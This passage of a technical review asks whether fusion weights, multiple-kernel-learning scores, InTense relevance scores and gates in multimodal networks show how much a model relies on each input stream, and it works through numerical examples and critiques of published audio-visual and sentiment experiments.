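One might correct for scale by dividing each stream's weight in the joint model by its weight in the separate model. On CREMA-D, this gives 0.60 for audio and 0.86 for video, which appears to favour video. On Kinetics-Sounds, it gives 0.83 and 0.68, which favours audio. The correction assumes that the features have the same scale in both models, which seems to be false on CREMA-D. Dividing the mean logit by the mean weight there gives about 60 for audio and 82 for video in the separate models, but 89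 and 37 in the joint model. Each unit of video weight therefore produced less than half as much logit in the joint model as in the separate one. The video features may have shrunk, or they may have lined up less well with the weights.

The logit figures are also uncertain. Ma and Chen report "mean values" without saying whether they averaged absolute values, the scores of the correct class, or all the raw scores. An average of all the raw scores would mean little, because only the differences between logits matter. The comparison is still good evidence that the two measures can disagree, but 3.26 shouldn't be taken as the ratio of the model's reliance on audio to its reliance on video.

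### Whether the conclusions follow

Ma and Chen conclude from the heatmaps that the models "tend to rely predominantly" on audio. This treats the weights as a measure of reliance, and the results from their own separate models show why that is unsafe. They could have tested the claim by scrambling or removing each stream and measuring the loss of accuracy, but they report no such test. They also don't report the norms of the features, so readers can't calculate how much of the difference in weights is due to scale. Nor do they report how much the results vary between training runs with different random seeds.

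The conclusion about the joint models may still be right, but the evidence for it comes from the logits and other experiments rather than the weights. The logits point the same way as the weights on both datasets, and other papers find that jointly trained networks neglect video on CREMA-D.

They attribute the difference in weights to differences between the streams' data, and describe the fused model's unequal weights as an incorrect carry-over. This is harder to accept for the model with pretrained encoders. With the encoders frozen, fitting the fusion layer is a *convex* problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest possible loss. If training ran long enough, no other weights would fit the training clips noticeably better, so unequal weights would be part of a good solution.

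Those weights could still give poor accuracy on new clips. If the audio encoder had memorised its training clips, for example, the fusion layer would receive audio features that looked more reliable than they were. This would be a real fault, but finding it requires measuring accuracy on new clips with different fusion weights. Ma and Chen recommend adaptive weights without testing whether they improve accuracy.

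Ma and Chen's last experiment compares weights with accuracy for each category. The accuracies of the separate audio and video models varied a lot by category, but the fusion weights favoured audio throughout. They conclude that the model can't match its weights to how well each stream performs, and that developers should balance the streams category by category.

Smaller audio features would be enough to produce this pattern, and so would a component shared by the audio weights of all classes. Even without these problems, the accuracy of a separate model measures how informative its input is, and the best weights need not be larger for the more informative input.

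Ma and Chen could run a fairer test on the same data by checking whether the audio-to-video weight ratio is higher for the categories in which audio is more accurate. Rescaling all of a stream's features by one factor changes its weights by the same factor in every category, so the relative difference between any two categories' ratios stays the same. CREMA-D's six categories are few for this test, but Kinetics-Sounds has over thirty. They would need to centre the weights across classes first, and rescaling individual features by different factors could still affect the result.

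### Learning order in linear networks

As described earlier, the linear networks of Zhang and colleagues learn one stream before the other, and differences in input scale can put the less useful stream first. For two uncorrelated features, the theory gives the exact range in which the order is misleading. Suppose the video feature has *k* times the standard deviation of the audio feature, with *k* greater than 1. The network learns video first, even though audio contributes more to the correct output, whenever

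*k* < (correct audio weight) / (correct video weight) < *k*².

For *k* = 8, this covers every ratio from 8 to 64. Someone who read the weights during the pause between the two streams would conclude that only the video input matters.

The pause lasts longer when the streams are correlated. If the target is the sum of the two features, the first has *k* times the standard deviation of the second, and their correlation is *ρ*, the theory gives

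time to learn the second / time to learn the first = 1 + (*k*² − 1) / (1 − *ρ*²).

For *k* = 2, the second stream takes 4 times as long as the first when the two streams are uncorrelated, 5 times as long at a correlation of 0.5, and about 17 times as long at 0.9. Sound and video of the same event usually share much information, so a long delay is plausible in audio-visual models.

Linear networks that merge the streams in the first layer learn both at almost the same time, while those that merge them later learn one stream and then, after a pause, the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this in five-layer ReLU networks that received two images of handwritten digits, one of which might be noisy. With fusion in the first layer, the networks took 1.30 times as long to reach 50% accuracy on the second image as on the first, and with fusion in the fifth layer they took 6.38 times as long. In convolutional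 networks, the ratio rose from 1.04 to 2.53. The networks learned the less often corrupted image first, so here the stream learned faster was also the more reliable one.

The CREMA-D models combine their streams after deep encoders, where the theory predicts a long delay. However, the theory assumes a squared-error loss, under which the weights settle at fixed values, while under a softmax loss they can keep growing.

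### Learning speed or feature scale

Ma and Chen's experiments do not rule out speed, rather than scale, as the cause of unequal weights, because training the streams separately removes only the competition between them. If audio is easier to fit, an audio-only model will classify its training clips correctly sooner and spend the remaining epochs enlarging its weights. After the same number of epochs, its weights could be larger than a video-only model's because it learned faster.

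Pretraining the encoders doesn't remove differences in speed either, since the fusion layer still has to learn. A worked example shows how scale and speed interact there. Let the target be the sum of two unrelated signals, each with a variance of 1. The frozen audio encoder outputs the first signal multiplied by 2, and the frozen video encoder outputs the second multiplied by 0.5. The correct weights are 0.5 and 2. If both weights start at zero and training minimises half the mean squared error in infinitely small steps, each weight at time *t* is

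correct weight × (1 − *e*^(−variance × *t*)),

where the variance is that of the feature: 4 for audio and 0.25 for video.

| Training time | Audio weight | Video weight | Spread of contributions (audio, video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.33, 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.98, 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 1.00, 0.92 |

At first, audio has the larger weight because its features are larger and it learns faster. Later, video has the larger weight because its smaller features need more weight. The large audio weights in Ma and Chen's pretrained models could therefore come from a short training run with audio features larger than the video features, or from a long run with audio features smaller than the video features. Audio might also have larger weights because it is more useful for the task. The feature norms and a plot of the weights over time would help distinguish these cases.

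The older explanation, that joint training holds back one encoder, can't fully account for unequal weights, because the weights remain unequal when each encoder trains alone. But joint training may still do harm. On CREMA-D, the video logits drop from 1.48 to 0.58, as one would expect if audio had stopped the video encoder from learning properly.

### Which stream is stronger on CREMA-D

Ma and Chen call audio the strong stream, and the papers on MMCosine and online logit modulation treat it as the dominant one. Newer results suggest that this depends on the encoders and the training. In *PDMP*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on CREMA-D and found that video was more accurate than audio, but the order was reversed inside the joint model. They distinguish the stream that does better when trained alone from the one that leads during joint training, and argue that developers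 can't identify the first from a joint model's branches.

*Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of each stream after different kinds of joint training. With ordinary training, audio reached 61.96% and video 38.58%. With the paper's own method, IIBalance, audio rose to 68.53% and video to 80.55%. The ordinary model had evidently failed to learn most of what it could have from video.

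Hurt (2026), in *Oracle Complementarity Is Not Realizable Complementarity in Frozen-Encoder Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition*, kept the video encoders fixed and swapped the audio encoder. One audio encoder descended from a model that had trained on CREMA-D itself. It reached 89.8% accuracy, and a related encoder without that history reached 68.6%. The table collects these figures, in percent:

| Source | Setting | Audio | Video |
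|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Probes after ordinary joint training | 56.3 | 32.3 |
| Zong and colleagues | Separate models | 52.5 | 41.9 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Ordinary joint training | 62.0 | 38.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues | IIBalance | 68.5 | 80.6 |
| Hurt | Audio encoder with earlier exposure to CREMA-D | 89.8 | 65.2 |
| Hurt | Audio encoder without it | 68.6 | 65.2 |

The papers divide the data differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the video figures vary too much, from 32% to 81%, to call either stream inherently strong or weak. Zong and colleagues used a single frame from each clip, which may have hurt their video model's performance.

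Hurt's results also show that the accuracy lost by removing one stream depends on the encoder used for the other. Concatenating both streams gave 91.9% accuracy with the first audio encoder and 78.7% with the second. Leaving out video would lower accuracy by 2.1 points with the first encoder and 10.1 points with the second, although the video features were identical. Leaving out audio would lower it by 26.7 and 13.5 points, respectively.

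To check that accuracy, rather than some other difference between the encoders, caused this, Hurt added random noise to the first encoder's features. As audio accuracy fell, the share of clips that only video classified correctly rose. At 69% audio accuracy, that share matched the second encoder's. Showing that audio naturally gets large weights would require the same kind of check, with several encoders for each stream.

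### Whether unequal weights are a fault

Much of this research starts from the idea that a good model should use its streams equally. Wei, Luo and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of the audio logits to the video logits, measured as sums of absolute values. On CREMA-D, equalising the two improved accuracy, but the best ratio was 0.71, with larger video logits. On AVE, a dataset of everyday events where audio alone does better than video alone, equalising them made the model worse.

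These results are useful evidence against treating equal contributions as a general target. The accompanying theory, that a stream's scaling factor should rise with its informativeness, is less convincing because it conflicts with the earlier result that independent, calibrated streams should all have a factor of 1.

In *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025), Wei, Luo and Luo multiplied the audio encoder's gradient by five on CREMA-D. Accuracy rose, although audio was already the leading branch and the change should have worsened the imbalance. The 2026 paper, which all three also worked on, instead recommends slowing the audio encoder's training and speeding up the video encoder's on the same dataset. Both changes might help if the original model was undertrained, since each speeds up one of the encoders.

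The 2025 paper argues that each stream's contribution should be inversely proportional to the variance of its predictions. If the variance were calculated over the whole dataset, this rule would give all the weight to a stream that produced the same output for every clip. In practice, the method uses the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a stream is confident, so an overconfident stream can get too much weight.

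Xiong and colleagues' method has the same difficulty. They set each stream's "information budget" from the average confidence of a separately trained model, then aim to make each stream's contribution proportional to its budget. Their comparison of methods also shows that accuracy can improve without balance improving. A method called AGM raised the fused model's accuracy on CREMA-D from 70.83% to 77.86%, while video-only accuracy fell slightly, from 38.58% to 37.54%.

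The balance between streams can also differ from clip to clip. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) compares the probabilities that the audio and video parts of a model give to the correct class. On CREMA-D, the difference was close to zero for most clips, but a smaller group formed a second peak away from zero. As with the day and night cameras, a single set of fusion weights can't show this variation between clips.

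## Normalisation that makes weights comparable

Unlike the networks in the audio-visual experiments, those of Varshneya and colleagues were designed to have readable fusion weights. Their method, InTense (for "interpretable tensor fusion"), fixes the scale of every stream's features before the fusion layer and gives interactions between streams their own weight blocks. It is the best worked-out case for reading relevance from weights. InTense builds on multiple kernel learning, an older technique that provides the formula for its scores and some reasons to be cautious about them.

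### Multiple kernel learning

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two examples are. A developer who classifies photos might have one kernel for colour and another for texture. Multiple kernel learning adds them up,

combined similarity = β₁ × (colour similarity) + β₂ × (texture similarity),

and learns the weights β together with the classifier. Each kernel acts like a stream with a frozen encoder, and multiplying a kernel by β is the same as multiplying that stream's features by √β.

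The βs need a limit, because training could otherwise make them enormous and escape the penalty on the classifier's other weights. Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues (2010), in *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning*, require that

(β₁^*p* + β₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*) ≤ 1.

With *p* = 1, the kernel weights β have a fixed sum, and training often sets some of them to zero. Larger values of *p* make the weights more equal, and as *p* approaches infinity, every weight approaches 1.

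The same classifier can therefore have different kernel weights depending on the penalty. *A Unifying View of Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) points out that some versions of the method contain the kernel weights only implicitly, so developers have to recover them after training. *Regularization Strategies and Empirical Bayesian Learning for MKL* (2010) lists the formulas for recovering them. If the classifier's weight blocks for two kernels have norms of 3 and 1, the first kernel's β is 3 times the second's with *p* = 1, about 2.1 times with *p* = 2, and equal to it when the kernels are simply added.

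The most accurate *p* doesn't always give the sparse weights that are easiest to read. Binder, Nakajima and colleagues (2011), in *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning*, combined 32 kernels to recognise objects in photos. For 15 of the 20 kinds of object, values of *p* between the two extremes gave the best results.

Kloft and colleagues found a case where *p* = 1 gave misleading weights. They used five kernels to find where genes start in DNA. On their own, the kernels had areas under the ROC curve of 0.89, 0.86, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. With *p* = 1, training concentrated the weight on the best kernel, and the classifier did worse than one that added all five equally. The kernel that scored 0.74 got a small weight, even though it had little in common with the others and so probably carried information that they lacked.

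They also ran a simulation in which they knew which of 50 kernels were informative. With 800 training examples, the classifiers predicted well, but their kernel weights were still relatively far from the true ones. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

### What the theorem proves

Varshneya and colleagues replace the fixed kernels with encoders that learn. For two streams, their model without interactions, which they call MNL, computes

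score = √β₁ (*w*₁ · *a*) + √β₂ (*w*₂ · *v*) + bias,

with a penalty on the squared norms of *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the same limit on the βs as before. Their first theorem is that a developer can drop the βs, train an ordinary fusion layer with a different penalty, and calculate the βs afterwards. If ‖*w*ₘ‖ is now the L2 norm of stream *m*'s weight block in the ordinary fusion layer, its relevance score is

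βₘ = ‖*w*ₘ‖^(2/(*p*+1)) / (Σ ‖*w*ⱼ‖^(2*p*/(*p*+1)))^(1/*p*),

where the sum runs over all streams. With *p* = 1, this becomes

βₘ = ‖*w*ₘ‖ / Σ ‖*w*ⱼ‖,

which is the stream's share of the summed norms.

The proof starts by multiplying each √β into its weight block. The βs then disappear from the score and remain only in the penalty, which becomes the sum of each block's squared norm divided by its β. Suppose the new blocks have norms of 3 and 1, and *p* = 1, so the βs add up to 1. An equal split gives a penalty of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. The best split is 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16. This is the square of 3 + 1, and in general the smallest penalty is the square of the summed norms. Training can therefore penalise that quantity directly, without calculating the βs.

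The theorem shows that two training problems are equivalent. It gives β a precise meaning, the split of the budget that minimises the penalty, but it doesn't connect β to output reliance or performance reliance. The formula doesn't include the features, so the rescaling described earlier still changes the scores. If the two blocks each have a norm of 1, both streams score 0.5, but multiplying the video features by 100 and dividing the video weights by 100 reduces the video's score to about 0.01.

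It is also unclear why the relevance score should be β rather than √β, which multiplies the features in the original model. When Varshneya and colleagues introduce √β, they describe it as indicating relevance, but they use β in the theorem. If two streams have norms of 3 and 1, the first is 3 times as relevant as the second using β, and about 1.7 times as relevant using √β.

### Vector-wise batch normalisation

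To make the norms comparable, Varshneya and colleagues fix the scale of each stream's features with *vector-wise batch normalisation* (VBN). For each small batch of training examples, it does the following to each stream:

1. Calculate the average feature vector.
2. Subtract this average from every example's vector.
3. Calculate the average squared length of the resulting vectors and take its square root.
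4. Divide every vector by that number.

Suppose a batch of four clips has video features (13, 4), (7, 4), (13, −4) and (7, −4). The average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (3, 4), (−3, 4), (3, −4) and (−3, −4). Each has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) for the first clip and the same numbers with different signs for the others. The result would be the same if the encoder had made all its features 100 times larger.

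Ordinary batch normalisation standardises each feature separately, then usually multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. VBN uses one divisor for the whole stream, so it keeps the relative sizes of features within the stream. It also leaves out the learned scale, because that could enlarge or shrink the stream again.

Varshneya and colleagues added this step after preliminary experiments in which high activations (large feature values) made the scores misleading. However, the appendix they cite for these experiments reports only a different problem, overly high scores for interactions. They give no figures for how much high activations distorted the scores or how much VBN corrected them.

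After VBN, a block's norm is also only an upper limit on the standard deviation of its stream's contribution. The two are equal only if all the stream's variation lies in the direction of the weights. In the example, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a norm of 1, but their contributions have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8.

The gap can be large for streams with many features. If a stream has *d* uncorrelated features that all vary equally, the standard deviation of its contribution is at most the norm divided by √*d*, whatever the weights. A stream with 768 such features therefore needs about 3.5 times the norm of a stream with 64 to make an equally variable contribution. The penalty should reduce this problem when the encoders are trainable, because a trainable encoder, unlike a frozen one, can put more of its variation into useful directions, which allows smaller fusion weights.

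Multiple kernel learning raises a similar problem. Kloft and colleagues rescale each kernel so that the data have a total variance of 1, which is the kernel equivalent of VBN. *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* (2007) also uses this rescaling in simulations, but notes that it was sometimes suboptimal in earlier experiments. Those experiments tried penalties that grew with the rank of the kernel matrix, the number of independent directions in which the features vary.

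### Keeping interactions separate

InTense adds interaction blocks to MNL. If one stream contains a constant feature, an interaction block can copy the other stream, and the penalty favours such copies.

For two streams, applying VBN before and after multiplying prevents this kind of copying, because subtracting the average turns a constant feature into zero. With three streams, copying is still possible. Suppose the second and third streams share a feature that is randomly 1 or −1. The feature averages zero in each stream, but the product of the two is always 1, so the product of all three streams equals the first stream's feature.

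The remedy is *iterative batch normalisation*. If the three features *x*, *y* and *z* already have averages of zero, the three-way interaction becomes

*xyz* − mean(*xy*) × *z* − mean(*xz*) × *y* − mean(*yz*) × *x* − mean(*xyz*).

In the example, *xyz* equals *x* and mean(*yz*) is 1, so the fourth term removes the copy. The other averages are zero, so the interaction is zero, as it should be. A final division puts the interaction on the same scale as the other blocks.

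A second theorem shows that after this step, the average contribution of any smaller group of streams to the interaction is zero. Varshneya and colleagues conclude that an interaction can't reproduce the effects of fewer streams, but it can if the streams are correlated. For example, suppose a dog barks in a third of the clips, and the audio and video features are both 2 in those clips and −1 in the rest. Their product is 4 or 1, averaging 2. Subtracting the average gives 2 or −1, which is the original feature. The theorem still holds, but the interaction duplicates the audio and video features. A model could put all its weight on the interaction, which would then score highly even though the task doesn't need it.

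### Tests on synthetic data

SynthGene, the first test, has ten streams, each a random string of 100 letters from A, C, G and T. Three streams sometimes contain a seven-letter sequence that identifies the class. It appears with probability 0.2 in the second stream, 0.3 in the fourth and 0.5 in the seventh. A perfect detector limited to one of these streams would have to guess whenever the sequence was missing, so it would be right about 60%, 65% or 75% of the time, respectively.

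InTense gave these three streams higher scores the more often they contained the sequence, and gave the other seven very low scores. The accuracies of separate models trained on single streams followed the same pattern. This is a success, but the test is easy. All ten streams contain the same kind of data, so their features probably have similar scales even without normalisation. The sequences also appear independently in each stream, given the class, so no stream is redundant or cancels another's noise. A harder test would give the streams different encoders, or make some streams near-copies of each other.

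The second test is an exclusive-or problem with three streams. The label is 1 if exactly one of the first two streams contains a special sequence, and the third stream is irrelevant. InTense correctly gave a high score only to the interaction between the first two. MultiRoute, an earlier method for scoring streams and interactions, favoured the interaction among all three. So did InTense when it used VBN without the iteration, which is good evidence that the extra subtractions matter. The test also shows an advantage of InTense over an ordinary linear fusion layer, which can't learn an exclusive-or.

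### Scores and single-stream accuracy

Varshneya and colleagues also trained InTense on real data. MOSI and MOSEI contain videos of people giving opinions, MUStARD contains sarcastic and sincere lines from television shows, and UR-FUNNY contains humorous and serious excerpts from TED talks. To check the relevance scores, they compared each stream's score with the accuracy of a separate model trained on that stream alone. The table lists each stream's accuracy in percent, followed by its relevance score.

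| Dataset | Text | Audio | Video | InTense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI | 74.2, 0.75 | 65.5, 0.11 | 66.3, 0.14 | 79.7 |
| MOSEI | 78.8, 0.85 | 66.4, 0.05 | 67.2, 0.10 | 81.5 |
| MUStARD | 68.6, 0.78 | 64.9, 0.07 | 65.7, 0.16 | 69.6 |
| UR-FUNNY | 58.3, 0.77 | 57.2, 0.15 | 57.3, 0.07 | 65.1 |

They conclude that the most accurate stream gets a high relevance score. That is true, but text is the most accurate stream in all four datasets, so anything that generally favoured text would produce the same result. The size of the scores is harder to defend. On UR-FUNNY, text is only about one percentage point more accurate than audio or video, but its score is five times the audio score and eleven times the video score. On MOSEI, text leads the next stream by 11.6 points, but its score there is only slightly higher.

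One possible reason is the sparsity penalty, since all the experiments used *p* = 1. Another is redundancy. Suppose two streams each have one feature with a standard deviation of 1, their correlations with the label are 0.50 and 0.45, and their correlation with each other is 0.8. Ordinary least squares gives weights of 0.39 and 0.14, so the slightly better stream has 74% of the total. Adding an L1 penalty of 0.2 times the sum of absolute weights to half the mean squared error changes the weights to 0.28 and 0.03, which raises the better stream's share to 91%.

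However, redundancy can't be the whole explanation on UR-FUNNY. In the example, the second stream raises the explained variance only from 25% to 25.7%. On UR-FUNNY, InTense was 6.8 points more accurate than text alone, and even MNL, which has no interactions, was 5.1 points more accurate. Audio and video therefore seem to provide useful information that text doesn't. The score evidently doesn't measure how much accuracy the other streams add, since text's score was almost the same on MUStARD, where InTense beat text alone by only 1.0 point.

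A stream's score may also depend on how many features it has. The best settings listed for UR-FUNNY give one stream 768 features and the other two 64 each, without identifying the streams. If all the features were uncorrelated and varied equally, and the three streams' contributions also varied equally, the wide stream could score 0.63 and the others 0.18 each. If text is the wide stream, its width could explain some of its lead. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the encoders were trainable and a sample command for the same dataset uses widths of 32, 32 and 64.

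The three scores add up to about 1 in every dataset, which leaves nothing for interactions. This is puzzling for MUStARD, where Varshneya and colleagues report elsewhere that interactions are crucial and that text isn't dominant. The scores in the table may cover only the single-stream blocks. The scores also have no error bars, although InTense's accuracies are averages over ten runs.

More fundamentally, single-stream accuracy measures how informative a stream is, so even a perfect match with the scores wouldn't show that they measure what the fused model relies on. Reliance matters here because Varshneya and colleagues hope that InTense will expose social biases, such as a loan model that gives too much weight to a person's apparent gender. They could have tested the scores by scrambling each stream and measuring the loss of accuracy. They mention an existing method of this kind but object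 that it needs several passes through the network, though the extra computation would be small for three streams.

### Normalising after or during training

A developer can also standardise the features of a model that has already been trained. If a video stream's features have an average vector *m* and a scale *s*, calculated as in VBN but over the whole dataset, then

V*v* + bias = (*s*V) × (*v* − *m*)/*s* + (V*m* + bias).

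The new weight block is *s*V, and the constant V*m* moves into the bias. Every logit stays the same, so the new weights describe the original model. The normalisation takes only one pass over the data and works with any linear fusion layer. Calculating the spread of each stream's full contribution, the measure recommended earlier, requires no more data.

Normalising during training produces a different model because it changes the gradients that reach the encoders and which stream the penalty restricts most. The earlier ridge regression example shows the difference. The label was the sum of two unrelated signals, and the video feature had four times the spread of the audio feature.

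| Procedure | Audio weight | Video weight | Audio's share of the weights | Spread of contributions (audio, video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on raw features | 0.50 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.50, 0.94 |
| Standardise that model afterwards | 0.50 | 0.94 | 35% | 0.50, 0.94 |
| Standardise before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50, 0.50 |

The first two rows describe one model, which depends more on video because the penalty restricted audio more. Standardising after training reveals this imbalance, while standardising before training removes it. A hospital that wants to audit a model it already uses should therefore standardise after training, because retraining with normalisation would mean assessing a different model.

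A developer building a new model can normalise during training so that an arbitrary difference in scale no longer determines which stream the penalty favours. Doing so doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy in Varshneya and colleagues' experiments. MNL was 1.2 to 5.6 points more accurate than plain concatenation on the four video datasets, but it also used a different penalty, so the gain can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

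However, if a stream's features barely vary, dividing by their spread can turn negligible noise into a full-sized input. Some normalisations also discard information. Kloft and colleagues describe one that rescales every example's feature vector to a length of 1, which removes any information carried by the length. MMCosine also removes the weight norms, so they can no longer be compared.

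## Gates and attention weights as measures of reliance

The fusion weights discussed so far stay fixed after training, so they can't show that a system depends on its colour camera by day and its thermal camera by night. A gate can, because the model recomputes it for each example. Attention weights, which transformer networks use to combine pieces of text or image, also change with the input. Both seem to reflect more closely what the model used for a given prediction, but they still multiply features of unknown size, and those features often contain information from other streams.

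### What a gate multiplies

With one gate per stream, a linear fusion layer computes

score = (audio gate) × A*a* + (video gate) × V*v* + bias,

so a stream's contribution is its gate times its weight block times its features. Many models pass the gates through a softmax so that they add up to 1, but this doesn't make the contributions comparable. If the gates are 0.8 for audio and 0.2 for video, and A*a* and V*v* are 0.5 and 4, audio adds 0.4 to the score and video adds 0.8.

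The rescaling argument for fixed weights also applies to softmax gates. In a model with no bias, one can multiply the video gate by *c* before the softmax divides by the total, and divide the video weights by *c*. For each example, this divides every class score by the same positive number, (original audio gate) + *c* × (original video gate), so each example keeps the same highest-scoring class. With *c* = 9, gates of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.1 and 0.9. The scores shrink to a fifth, which makes the probabilities less extreme, but if the original gates were 0.5 for every example, multiplying both weight blocks by 5 would restore the original scores exactly.

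Gates also make it harder to determine how much each stream contributes to a prediction. Most models compute each gate from all the streams, so replacing the video changes the audio gate and therefore the audio's contribution. A video stream with weights of zero could still affect every prediction by changing how much the audio counts.

*Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of gate values that are misleading if taken at face value. One model in the paper uses laboratory tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG) to pick out a patient's chest X-ray from a set of candidates. A gate of 1 leaves a stream's feature vector unchanged, and a gate of 0 moves it towards a learned neutral vector. The gates averaged 0.37 for the laboratory tests and 0.46 for the ECG, which suggests that the model replaced more than half of each vector. But the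 vectors hardly changed direction. The cosine similarity between the original and gated vectors averaged 0.94 for the laboratory tests and 0.95 for the ECG, where 1 means no change in direction.

One possible reason is that the model has a separate setting for the strength of the gating. The share of the original vector that it keeps is

1 − strength + strength × gate.

At a strength of 0.2, a gate of 0.37 keeps 87% of the vector. At full strength, it keeps 37%.

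Gates and their effects can even move in opposite directions. Rheude and colleagues trained the same kind of model on health data from the UK Biobank, once using only people with complete data and once including people with missing data. In the second case, the average gates rose from 0.57 to 0.58 for blood metabolites and from 0.39 to 0.49 for health records. Higher gates should mean smaller changes, and so higher cosine similarities, but the similarities fell from 0.89 to 0.78 for metabolites and from 0.82 to 0.65 for health records. Rheude and colleagues conclude that average gates are hard to interpret by themselves, because they combine many different decisions and depend on the other parts of the gating mechanism.

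### Streams that mix before the gate

Another difficulty has nothing to do with scale. In many models, the streams exchange information through cross-attention before they reach the gate. Suppose the image features *v* have already taken in some text *t*, so that the "image" stream now holds *v* + 2*t*. If all the fusion weights are 1 and the gates are 0.4 for text and 0.6 for the image, the score is

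0.4*t* + 0.6(*v* + 2*t*) = 1.6*t* + 0.6*v*.

The image has the larger gate, but most of what passes through that gate is text. If *t* and *v* vary equally, the score depends far more on the text.

This may have happened in a model that predicts film genres from plot summaries and posters, described by Wang and Shang (2026), in *PQFA*. In each of its cross-attention layers, the text stream takes in information from the image, and the image stream then takes in information from the updated text. The model combines the two resulting vectors with a separate gate for each of their 128 numbers:

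fused = gate × text vector + (1 − gate) × image vector.

For most films, and across genres, most gate values were below 0.5, so they gave more weight to the image than to the text. Yet a model trained on text alone scored an F1 of 63.9, against 32.6 for one trained on images alone. When Wang and Shang replaced the plot summaries of 90% of the test films with empty text, the full model's score fell from 68.3 to 37.0. Blanking out 90% of the posters lowered it only to 64.2.

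Wang and Shang warn against reading the gate values as measures of how important the raw text and image are. They describe the gates as routing weights between two streams that each already contain information from both inputs. This explanation is reasonable, although they don't measure how much text information the image stream contains. A difference in scale between the two streams' vectors could also contribute to the gate values, since the model doesn't fix the vectors' lengths just before the gate.

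*Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) gives more direct evidence of mixing. Its model classifies styles of humour in short videos. The text stream goes straight to its own classifier, while audio and video first attend to the other streams. The gates then weight the three streams' logits. The table shows one version of the model, with accuracies in percent. "Accuracy inside the model" is the accuracy of each stream's classifier when it predicts without the other two classifiers, and the last column gives the percentage points of accuracy lost when the model is trained without that stream.

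| Stream | Accuracy of a separate model | Accuracy inside the model | Average gate | Loss when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.41 | 12.2 |
| Audio | 62.9 | 54.9 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Video | 45.6 | 62.2 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

Predictions from the "video" stream inside the model are almost 17 points more accurate than predictions from video alone, presumably because the stream also contains information from text and audio. Its gate is nearly as large as the text gate and twice as large as the audio gate, but leaving out video hurts performance no more than leaving out audio. The gate may accurately reflect how much the model uses the mixed stream, but it is a poor guide to whether the video input is needed.

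With a different text encoder, video had the highest average gate, 0.44 against 0.36 for text. This contradicts Kenneth and colleagues' claim that the stream they shield from cross-attention, here text, consistently has the highest average gate.

They also trained a model in which all three streams attend to one another, so each stream no longer contains only the input it is named after. The "video" stream reached 69.7% and the "text" stream only 55.3%, although text is by far the more informative input. They attribute the low text figure to mixing text with weaker inputs. It could also be low because the shared classifier was never trained to work with one stream at a time, which they acknowledge in an appendix.

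### Learned gates and equal gates

If gates identify the right stream for each example, replacing them with equal gates should lower accuracy. Kenneth and colleagues compared learned gates with fixed gates of one third each in five settings. The learned gates were more accurate in four settings, by 0.04 to 1.45 points, and less accurate in the fifth, by 0.12 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between data splits, which was typically several points in the settings with repeated trials.

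Wang and Shang found a similarly modest benefit from gating. Without the extra features that their method adds after fusion, gating gave an F1 score of 67.6 on films, compared with 66.9 for a plain average of the two streams. On a dataset of news articles, accuracy was 84.7% with gating and 83.5% with averaging.

These results are evidence that the gates add little to accuracy, but not that a trained model ignores them, because a model trained with equal gates can compensate by changing its weight blocks and features. To test whether a trained model depends on its gates, a developer could keep everything else fixed, give each example the gates computed for a different example, and measure the loss of accuracy.

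Gates that vary between examples can also help where fixed ones don't. On the complete UK Biobank data, Rheude and colleagues' model retrieved the right record 68.2% of the time with its usual gates, 65.7% with no gates, and 64.5% with learned weights that were the same for every example. The average gate is therefore a poor summary, because averaging removes the variation that made the gates useful.

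### How gates respond to damaged inputs

The best evidence for gates comes from experiments in which researchers damage an input and check whether its gate closes. Early results were mixed. In *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested NetGated, an older design that computes one fusion weight per sensor. The task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from nine streams of motion data. In the damaged examples, eight of the nine streams contained only random noise. The researchers compared one stream's weights when it was noise with its weights when it was the only clean stream.

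NetGated often gave this stream a weight around 0.4 when it was noise, and often a low weight when it was the only useful input. On a separate task, identifying drivers from 15 vehicle measurements, NetGated was less accurate than a network without gates (62.2% against 65.4%) when two-thirds of the examples had only five clean measurements.

Shim and colleagues then trained a separate predictor on each sensor and added a penalty that pushes a sensor's fusion weight down when its predictor does badly. In the motion task, this kept the weight mostly between 0.06 and 0.1 for the noisy stream and between 0.33 and 0.45 for the clean one. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.1% on a test set in which a third of the examples were undamaged and the rest had only one clean stream. The gates became a much better sign of which sensor was working, partly because the penalty trained them to be. But the penalty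 ties each gate to how informative its sensor is, which may differ from how much the fused model relies on that sensor.

Rheude and colleagues saw gates respond without such a penalty. They built an artificial task with two supporting inputs and replaced one of them with the corresponding input from another example. This is harder to detect than noise, because the replacement looks normal by itself. The gate on the replaced input was lower than the gate on the other. In the version of the task where one of the two was always replaced, gating raised accuracy from 33.1% to 87.3%.

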